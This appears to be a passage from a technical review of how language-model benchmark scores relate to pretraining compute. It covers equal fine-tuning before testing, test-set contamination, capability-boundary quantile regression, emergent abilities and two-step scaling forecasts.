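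The cleanest compute-only curve may come from models that have all had heavy targeted training, although the usual procedure starts by choosing models with none. Outsiders rarely know how much practice a base model has had on the test task, and they cannot remove it. They can only add more until further practice makes little difference.

Such a curve shows how much compute helps models that have been prepared for one task. It doesn't show how fast a domain improves when developers only scale up general training, which the baseline was supposed to measure. It also can't show how much targeting adds, because every model on the curve has already been targeted. The gap between scores before and after tuning could serve as an estimate of the effect of practice, but it would be an underestimate for any model already trained on the task during pretraining.

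The table also shows that the amount of tuning can change how two domains compare. Without tuning, GSM8K needs 1.7 times as much compute as MMLU before scores rise above chance. With 64,000 tuning examples for each benchmark, it needs 7.5 times as much. With 320,000 examples for GSM8K and 64,000 for MMLU, it needs 2.3 times as much. Two models tuned for one benchmark can be given the same training, but there is no obvious way to decide how many multiple-choice questions equal one worked mathematics problem. Equal tuning therefore works better for comparing models than for comparing domains.

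Cloze questions avoid part of this problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend them for multiple-choice benchmarks because scores then rise more smoothly with compute, even without tuning. They propose no similar substitute for GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same shift in the starting point to make forecasts. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, whose scores were still close to chance under ordinary prompting, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. They then fitted the formula

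E(D) = k · (log D)^a + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, and k, a and c are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues' forecasts were accurate to within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, on all four benchmarks they tried. The forecasts were made from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for scores to rise on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks. This links the specialist curve to the ordinary one, but only over a short range and within one family of models. Snell and colleagues also could not tell whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one. If it reveals an existing ability, scores after equal tuning are a reasonable measure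 of the base model, but if it speeds up learning, they partly measure how easily the model can be trained.

### How much depends on the tuning

Equal tuning reduced the newer models' lead less on harder benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on several of them without changing the practice data. The lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA, but only from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on MATH Level 5. The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 were both statistically significant.

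The newer models may be better at these tasks, or the practice data may have been a poor match. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer significant. For MATH Level 5, they suggest that the practice problems contained too little mathematical notation, but they did not test this. The evidence that practice explains the newer models' lead is therefore much stronger for school arithmetic than for competition mathematics.

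The same tuning may also help some models more than others. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that longer pretraining can make a model's parameters more fragile, so later tuning does more damage, and newer models tend to train on more text for their size. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, the standard settings lowered the scores of Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two Olmo models, all from 2024, and the researchers had to tune these more gently. To check whether their settings had favored older models, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training). The newer models went from half a point behind on MMLU to half a point ahead. The problem seems minor for MMLU, but the researchers did not run this check on GSM8K.

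The choice of practice data can make a much larger difference. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose replacing this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself, in two stages:

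1. The model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the model gets a reward for agreeing with it. This stage never uses the real answers.

Using a different example in the first stage changed the MATH500 results by less than 1%. Training on the test questions could still have inflated the scores, so Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same. For one small model on GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for conventional fine-tuning.

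The method can fail when a model starts without a workable approach to the task. On a set of clinical cases, a general-purpose model that skipped the first stage eventually diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because consistent answers earned the reward whether or not they were correct. Majority voting also works poorly for code, because agreement between sampled programs is weak evidence that they are correct. This seriously limits the method's use for comparing mathematics with programming.

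Wang and Heckel also applied the method to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it trained further for reasoning. The trained versions initially led by 27 points on average, but nearly all of that lead disappeared. Because the base model was already specialized in mathematics, this is weak evidence about general base models, although gaps also shrank among Llama models. One trained version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept its advantage, so equal preparation doesn't remove every difference between models.

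### Rankings after equal training

If practice causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, equal practice should make them agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training data, which produced 1,464 tuned models. They then compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

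The average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, this means two benchmarks ranked a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of 276 benchmark pairs. A base model's ability to predict new text before any tuning also correlated well with its scores afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. This suggests that the tuning mostly brought out differences that already existed between the models.

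These results bear on whether compute raises several abilities or only one. In Zhang and colleagues' principal component analysis of the scores, the first component accounted for 70% of the variation before tuning and 86% after. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. The share also increased with pretraining compute. The smaller components that Ruan and colleagues interpreted as reasoning and programming may therefore partly reflect which tasks each model had practised.

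Some differences between domains remained after tuning. The two mathematics benchmarks agreed more closely with each other (0.84) than with two benchmarks on science and physical common sense (0.66 on average). The 24 benchmarks include no programming tests, and Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. Neither agreement between rankings nor correlation between scores measures slopes.

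Equal tuning might also reduce developers' incentive to practise for particular benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a leaderboard as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise their scores. Under ordinary testing, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing its plan. If the organizer tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

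### Near-duplicates and leaked questions

Practising a task and seeing the test are harder to tell apart than these experiments suggest. Training text can contain a problem that is equivalent to a test question but worded differently, and filters that search for matching strings will miss it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has at least one such near-duplicate in Olmo 3's public training data.

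Training on near-duplicates of some questions can help a model answer others that the duplicates do not closely resemble. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, the short-story benchmark, raises its accuracy from 66% to about 86% on both halves but hardly changes its score on a separate set of detective puzzles. Gains like these would raise a benchmark's curve without much improvement in the wider domain. Equal tuning has the same weakness, because practice on one benchmark's style of question may not help with other tests in the domain.

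Having exact copies of test questions in the pretraining data is a different problem from practice on the task. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), small models' MATH scores rose with the number of copies of the test set in their pretraining data and with model size. Training on additional fresh text weakened the effect. The benefit of contamination therefore depends on model size and the amount of other training text, the same two quantities that determine compute.

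This also happens outside experiments, in recent base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four of them on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it had answered a question. Some then reproduced other test questions that were not in the prompt, along with the answers. A question counted as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer matched. By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, but none of MATH-500. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

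When the researchers marked all leaked questions as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This probably overcorrects for the questions they detected, since ERNIE might have solved some of them anyway, but the strict matching rule misses paraphrased questions.

More practice is unlikely to correct for leaks like these, because a tuned model may still remember the answers. It would be safer to leave such a model out of the curve, or to remove the leaked questions for every model. Otherwise the choice of benchmark could change how hard a whole domain looks. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17% when leaked questions count as wrong, but its MATH-500 score doesn't change.

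## The view that compute sets what post-training can reach

A base model's score can be a poor guide to what it could do after suitable training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Sham Kakade therefore study models' scores after post-training. They argue that pretraining compute predicts the best of these scores much more reliably than it predicts base models' scores. On this view, compute determines the highest score developers can reach in a domain, and how close they get depends on post-training.

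The capability boundary is a high quantile of post-trained models' scores, as a function of the compute used to pretrain their base models. If the boundary is stable over time, its height and steepness could measure how hard a domain is.

### Estimating a high quantile

A quantile is the value that a given share of the data lies at or below. The median is the 0.5 quantile, and 98% of models score at or below the 0.98 quantile. Ordinary regression estimates the average score at each level of compute, while quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile.

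It does this by penalizing errors unevenly. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value at the same compute, the penalty is

ρ(r) = max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

where τ is the chosen quantile. With τ = 0.98, a score 10 points above the curve costs 9.8 and a score 10 points below it costs 0.2. Each model above the curve pulls it up 49 times as hard as each model below pulls it down. The pulls balance when there are 49 models below for every one above, which leaves 2% above.

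The highest score at each level of compute is a less reliable measure because it depends on how many people have tried. The best of 600 attempts will usually beat the best of 10, even if the typical attempt is no better. A single unusual model can also set the maximum. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base reached only 36% and 8%. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that several groups usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions.

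The formula for the boundary is

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here z is log10 of pretraining compute. The floor, y₀, is the score the curve approaches at very low compute. L is the height of the rise, so y₀ + L is the ceiling, which cannot exceed 1. β sets how steep the rise is, and a shifts it left or right, with the midpoint at z = −a/β. If y₀ were 0 and L were 1, the curve would be a straight line in log-odds. The fit restricts β to zero or positive values, so the fitted boundary never falls as compute rises.

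They also smooth the penalty's sharp corner at r = 0, which makes the fit easier to compute but lets models up to about 8 points below the curve push it up slightly. This is probably why *Executive summary*, a reanalysis of the paper's released data, found about 99.4% of models on or below the fitted curves instead of 98%. The published boundaries are therefore a little higher than the true 98th percentile.

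### Attainable scores at 10^24 FLOPs

The data come from about 5,000 existing results and about 2,000 newly tested models. Most of the existing results are from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open models on six benchmarks under the same conditions until March 2025. The researchers ran the newly tested models, some released as late as the end of 2025, through the same pipeline. They assigned each post-trained model its base model's compute, leaving out the compute used for post-training. Because some token counts are missing, *Executive summary* could assign compute to only 3,663 of the 4,576 leaderboard results in the released data.

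The table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOPs, about 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3 8B. The last column comes from the reanalysis, which refitted the same formula with τ = 0.5 to find the median.

| Benchmark | Capability boundary | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 54% |
| BBH | 70% | 55% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | 41% |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | 21% |
| MuSR | 54% | 42% |
| GPQA | 42% | 31% |

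Each of the six benchmarks has its own curve, so no single model has to reach all six boundary scores. For example, a mathematics specialist may help set the boundary on MATH Level 5 but score poorly on IFEval.

The distance between the median and the boundary is 33 points on MATH Level 5 and 29 on IFEval, but only 11 to 16 on the other four benchmarks. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that developers differed much more in mathematics than on MMLU-Pro. However, percentage points understate the spread on GPQA, because guessing alone scores 25% there. Corrected for guessing, the distance in log-odds is about 1.2 on GPQA, 0.7 on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on MATH Level 5.

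Zhang, Jin and colleagues also tried other shapes for the boundary. A more flexible curve predicted later models' scores no better than the S-shaped curve did. A flat line that ignored compute had a penalty about 26% higher than the S-shaped curve's on those models. This percentage may understate how much knowing the compute helps, because most models lie well below the boundary and give even a perfect quantile curve a sizeable penalty.

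### How far base models fall below the boundary

To compare base models with the boundary, the researchers selected models that the leaderboard labels both official and pretrained. For each one, they measured the gap to the boundary at the same compute and the lift, which is the difference between the model's own score and the top scores of post-trained models built on it.

Base models lie fairly close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The lifts are likewise largest on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. This pattern holds across the whole range of compute.

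The result makes sense for IFEval, since base models have learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. A compute-only curve for instruction following may measure little more than how well a model guesses what the user wants. Such a curve is more reliable for factual knowledge, because even the best post-training adds little knowledge.

From one level of compute to the next higher level, base models' scores fell between 27% and 36% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the upper edge of the post-trained scores fell only 5% or 6% of the time. The researchers conclude that extra compute raises a model's potential more reliably than it raises the base model's score.

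Part of this contrast would appear even if compute had the same effect on both. In an invented example, scores at each level of compute follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average rises 3 points from each level to the next. With one model at each level, the model with more compute would score lower about 34% of the time. With 100 models at each level, the 98th percentile would fall only about 7% of the time. These rates are close to the reported ones, even though only the number of models differs. A fairer test would compare each base model with one randomly chosen post-trained version.

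The gaps have a similar problem. Each one compares a single base model's score with the 98th percentile of a large population, and the median model in that population is 33 points below that percentile on MATH Level 5. Much of a base model's gap could therefore be the difference between a typical model and an exceptional one. Measuring lift within a single base model removes differences between bases, but it still favours bases that many people have tuned. Llama 3 8B has 633 descendants in the paper's count, while the 70-billion-parameter models have far fewer.

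This objection applies more to the size of the gaps than to their order. Taking the top of a large group of tuned models exaggerates the gap on every benchmark, especially where the models differ most. They differ by 33 points on MATH Level 5 and 15 on MMLU-Pro, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. More plausibly, some developers trained for mathematics and others did not, in which case the wide spread on MATH Level 5 is a sign that mathematics responds strongly to targeted training.

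A comparison by model size better supports the idea of hidden potential. On MuSR, larger base models did not clearly outperform smaller ones, but larger post-trained models did better than smaller post-trained ones. Someone who looked only at base models would conclude that multi-step reasoning about stories does not improve with size.

### Which boundaries hold over time

A boundary is useful for planning only if it also holds for later models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered.

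The test, called coverage, measures the share of newer models that score at or below the old boundary. If the boundary still holds, that share should be about 98%. Coverage error is the actual share minus 98%, so a negative error means that more than 2% of the newer models scored above the boundary.

On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage stayed within 2 points of the target. According to *Executive summary*, the average error was +1.4 points for these four and −2.5 for MATH Level 5 and IFEval together. Randomly assigning models to periods in the reanalysis shrank the difference between the two groups from 3.9 points to 0.9, so the drift depends on when the models appeared.

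A positive error cannot exceed 2 points, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. A boundary that was far too high would therefore pass this test, so the researchers also checked the penalty ρ on later models and found it stable for the same four benchmarks.

IFEval and MATH Level 5 drifted differently. On IFEval, coverage was 6.7 points below target in the first comparison, 0.8 below in the second, and above target in the third. Developers seem to have learned quickly how to train for instructions that a program can check, and then gained little more. Although there were only three comparisons over about a year, coverage on MATH Level 5 fell short in all of them, by 5.0, 1.2 and 3.1 points.

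The newly tested models included families that had never appeared on the leaderboard, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Nearly all the best scores still fell below the old boundaries, except on MATH Level 5, where several new models scored well above the boundary. The mathematics boundary had risen mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute.

If that pattern is real, better training methods have made the mathematics curve steeper as well as higher. Its slope would then depend on when the models were trained, so comparing mathematics with knowledge could give a different answer in 2024 than in 2026.

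### What a 13-billion-parameter model can reach

A second model in the paper replaces compute with the number of parameters and includes the date directly:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx·g(t)

Logit means log-odds. As before, q is the 0.98 quantile, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, t is the release date and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The indicator g(t) is 0 before the leaderboard closed in March 2025 and 1 afterwards, so the effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one. The term δ allows for a jump between the two periods.

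| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable score at 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 3% | 15% |
| Attainable score at 13 billion parameters, latest date | 94% | 52% |
| Effect of size, early | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size, late | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The change in log-odds is 6.2 on MATH Level 5 and 1.8 on MMLU-Pro (about 2.7 after correcting for guessing). Zhang, Jin and colleagues conclude that small models have almost caught up with large ones in mathematics, while knowledge still depends on scale.

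The effects of model size complicate this conclusion. In the late period, greater size improves scores more on MATH Level 5 (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47) when measured in log-odds. But near the late scores in the table, the same proportional increase in size adds nearly three times as many percentage points on MMLU-Pro, because MATH Level 5 scores are already close to the maximum. Small models may have caught up in mathematics mainly because of this ceiling, and a harder test could again show a large advantage for bigger models.

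The models in the table also have similar parameter counts but different amounts of training compute. Llama 2 13B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, used about ten times as much. Some of the rise on both benchmarks must come from this extra pretraining, which helps to explain why the MMLU-Pro score at this size could rise from 15% to 52% while the boundary at a given compute barely moved.

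Extra pretraining cannot explain all of the rise in mathematics. A 13-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOPs after about 13 trillion tokens, so the late score of 94% is for roughly the same compute as the 54% boundary given earlier. The 54% boundary pools all leaderboard models up to March 2025, including those from before most of the gains, so an attainable mathematics score means little without a date.

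### Why the mathematics boundary moved

The paper attributes the shift in the mathematics boundary to algorithmic progress, which would include better post-training. But the boundary controls only for the amount of pretraining compute, not for the training text. Models built on Qwen2.5 entered the leaderboard only after the first period. If newer base models were trained on more mathematics, models built on them could raise the boundary even with the same post-training recipes.

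The coverage failures hint, though not clearly, that later training can push scores past the old boundary. In the last comparison, the largest coverage shortfall on MATH Level 5 was 15.5 points, for models whose bases used between 2.9 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. In that range, 17.5% of the newer models beat the old boundary. Qwen2-7B used about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, and the number of its descendants on the leaderboard rose from 58 in late 2024 to 133 in early 2025. Its pretraining data did not change between those periods, so if its descendants account for the high scores, later training must be the cause. However, Qwen2.5-3B is a newer base with similar compute, and the paper does not identify which models beat the boundary.

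The 633 descendants of Llama 3 8B would allow a cleaner test, since they share a base model and are spread over all four periods. If their top mathematics scores rose as fast as the overall boundary, pretraining data could not be the main cause of the rise. Other experiments address the same problem by applying one post-training recipe to several base models.

Leaked questions are another possible cause. Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for leaks in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February of that year. They predicted each model's log-odds on AIME from its log-odds on MATH-500 and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. They found a positive shift across 90 models, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they concede that modest contamination is still possible. The test also cannot rule out leaks in MATH Level 5, because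 MATH-500 was public before any of these models were released, and leaks of its questions could have raised scores in both groups.

### A boundary that already includes targeting

The capability boundary cannot be used as a compute-only curve, because it consists largely of the models whose training suited the benchmark best. Its height reflects pretraining compute, how skilled the people doing the post-training were, and how many of them cared about the domain. A domain that developers have neglected would have a low boundary and therefore look hard.

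This matters most for domains that the six benchmarks omit. Thousands of people have tuned open models for reasoning and instruction following, so the boundaries for those skills are probably close to the best that current methods can achieve. If far fewer people have tuned models for legal drafting, for example, the 98th percentile there would mostly describe models trained for something else.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues accept much of this. They call compute a practical way to organize the data and do not claim it is the only cause of performance. They describe the boundary as specific to the models observed, and say it could be too low if a rare type of model consistently does better at the same compute. A new training method or architecture could also raise it. In their framework, such a change would show up as a failure of coverage, and the remedy would be to refit the curve.

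Refitting is enough for a developer planning a training budget, but it is less helpful for measuring difficulty because the new curve would again combine the effects of compute and targeting. The boundary is more informative alongside a curve for base models. If the two are close together, as on MMLU-Pro, targeting has had little room to distort the comparison between models. A wide gap, as on MATH Level 5, gives a rough upper limit on what post-training has added so far at that level of compute, provided the base models had no targeted training of their own.

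The mathematics boundary may not depend on compute at all among some of the strongest models. The researchers applied their method to Epoch AI's data, which include many closed models. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a selected set of GPQA questions, rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not rise with it.

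## The view that benchmark curves are too irregular to compare domains

The previous three views assume that scores in a domain follow a regular curve, whether for base models, equally tuned models or the best post-trained ones. Sceptics doubt that scores on most benchmarks do. If a task's scores stay flat, jump and then stall, the measured slope depends mainly on which models were available, so a ranking of domains by slope means little.

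### Whether one gain predicts the next

Alyssa Vance published an early test of this in a May 2022 forum post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* Vance used published results for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and for smaller versions of it. For each BIG-Bench task, Vance compared the gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter version with the gain from that version to the full model. If some tasks respond more to scale than others, those that gained most in the first step should tend to gain most in the second. The correlation was zero, both for these tasks and for the subjects in MMLU. Gains between three sizes of Google's PaLM were also almost unrelated, with an R² of 0.04.

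Vance argued that random error, the obvious explanation, should push the correlation below zero, because the middle model's score enters both gains with opposite signs. If chance raises that model's score on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. A negative correlation did appear among the smallest Gopher models.

One commenter replied that a correlation of zero must then contain some real signal. Simple algebra supports this. Suppose a task gains s at each step and each score includes an independent error e. The two gains are s + e₂ − e₁ and s + e₃ − e₂, and their covariance across tasks is

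Var(s) − Var(e)

A correlation of zero would mean that real differences between tasks are about as large as the errors. Vance thought the two were unlikely to cancel in every dataset. The errors were certainly large, though, because many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points.

Other commenters suggested that, even without random error, every task could follow an S-curve that starts to rise at an unpredictable model size. The step from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters is a 40-fold increase, large enough for performance on a task to go from chance to near its ceiling, so the previous gain doesn't help predict the next one. Several people suggested switching to log-odds, but doing so left the correlation at zero.

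Gwern, another commenter, objected that comparing one pair of models gives a single observation, however many tasks it covers, and recommended plotting many models over several orders of magnitude. This seems right. Vance's result shows that three models are too few to rank tasks by slope, but it is much weaker evidence against curves fitted to dozens of models.

### Sharp rises and all-or-nothing scoring

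A month later, Jason Wei and colleagues described such sudden rises in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an ability as emergent if models perform at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance after it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition.

The fine-tuning experiments showed that practice on the test task can change where the rise starts. The scoring rule can also make the rise look sudden. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right, so a model's accuracy on each token can improve steadily while its score stays near zero. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about scoring in 2023, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts it.

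If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, its chance of getting a ten-token answer right is p^10.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Each token | Two-token answer | Ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10^21 | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10^22 | 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 10^23 | 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 10^24 | 90% | 81% | 35% |
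| 10^25 | 95% | 90% | 60% |

An analyst whose largest model was trained with 10^22 FLOPs would think the ten-token task almost impossible, although both tasks use the same underlying skill, which improves smoothly. Converting scores to log-odds does not remove the difference between the tasks. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOPs, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.5 to the log-odds for ten-token answers and 0.7 for two-token answers. A domain with long answers would therefore look harder if the analyst compared scores, but easier if the analyst compared slopes.

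Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's remedy was to give partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, they found that it improved smoothly with scale. The survey objects that this is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 may be only one token away from that but is off by 7,000.

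Other tests also suggest that a lack of partial credit does not fully explain the sharp rises. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) scores the word-unscrambling task by token edit distance. The scores rise steadily and then level off, but they differ little between easy and hard questions and correlate poorly with the share of fully correct answers. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three emergent tasks with several partial-credit measures, and the sharp rise appeared under all of them.

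All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains some sharp rises, but probably not all of them. Partial credit also creates a new problem for comparing domains, because each domain needs its own scoring rule and there is no agreed way to equate half a correct proof with half a working program.

### Tempting wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so answer length cannot explain irregular scores on them. One could instead track the probability that a model gives to the correct option, which rises smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this probability does not measure whether a model can tell the correct option from the others, which is what the questions test.

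*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) found that a major source of the irregularity is how models divide probability among the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question 40% probability. It answers correctly if each wrong option gets 20%, but incorrectly if one of them gets the full 60%. Predicting accuracy from compute therefore requires predicting how probability shifts among the wrong options, as well as how much goes to the correct one.

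The researchers tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model's score correlated with its pretraining compute at each stage of scoring. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. That share fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's probability relative to the listed options. Converting probabilities to right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

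The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, is smoother than accuracy, but it helped little because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. When probability shifts from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effects may not cancel out across questions.

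The probability that models assign to the wrong options also tends to rise with compute, perhaps because larger models are better at recognizing plausible answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might be able to model this for each question, but the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

This matters for measuring difficulty because people write the incorrect answer options. A model could learn two domains equally fast, yet the curve would be lower and more erratic for the domain whose question writers were better at inventing tempting mistakes.

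### How many tasks scale smoothly

The broadest evidence for the sceptics comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025). Gadre and colleagues had trained small models for their study and tested them on these tasks. Lourie and colleagues plotted the models' accuracy against their loss on general text and checked whether the points followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%).

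On the other 28 tasks, accuracy got worse as loss improved, changed direction, rose with heavy scatter, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply before leveling off. TruthfulQA is a familiar example of the first pattern, since scores in the Pythia family fell as compute increased.

The 39% figure probably makes benchmarks look less regular than they are. A flat start followed by a sharp rise and a plateau is an S-curve. Log-odds are meant to straighten S-curves, so Ruan and colleagues could accept some of these tasks as regular. Many of the models were also too small for the harder tasks. The largest run used about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than the 1.3 × 10^22 at which untuned models began to beat chance on MMLU in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment. A flat or noisy curve below that level of compute is weak evidence of how the task responds to compute.

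Small changes to an experiment can also change the shape of a curve. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with a second collection of models on ten shared tasks and highlighted three differences:

- CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but rose cleanly in the other collection. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options.
- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second collection, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' wider range.
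- MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed greatly.

They left another task, Social IQa, out of their analysis because one version of the testing software contained incorrect answers. An analyst unaware of the error might have concluded that models struggle with social situations.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better at CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on C4, a web dataset. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. Plotting scores against compute avoids this problem, because a model's compute does not depend on the text used to measure loss.

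### Forecasting in two steps

Researchers who are more optimistic about prediction reply that irregular accuracy can hide a regular process. The usual method is the two-step forecast that Meta used for Llama 3, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried it on eight tasks at the Allen Institute for AI. Their two equations are:

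L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L is the loss on the correct answer, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each task.

The researchers trained 16 small "ladder" models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on about 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

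| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
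| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four tasks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The two ARC forecasts were the worst because the first step predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low an accuracy for a given loss, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy. ARC scores also varied more between neighboring saved copies of the same model, which made them harder to predict by any method.

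An error of 10 points is enough to reorder the tasks. The forecasts put ARC Challenge below Social IQa for both target models, but the models scored higher on ARC Challenge. The forecasts also reversed the order of ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Someone using the ladder to rank domains would have underestimated how well larger models do on school science, even though the MMLU forecast was almost perfect.

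The choice of the eight tasks also favored regular curves. Bhagia and colleagues excluded BoolQ and Winogrande because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise consistently with scale.

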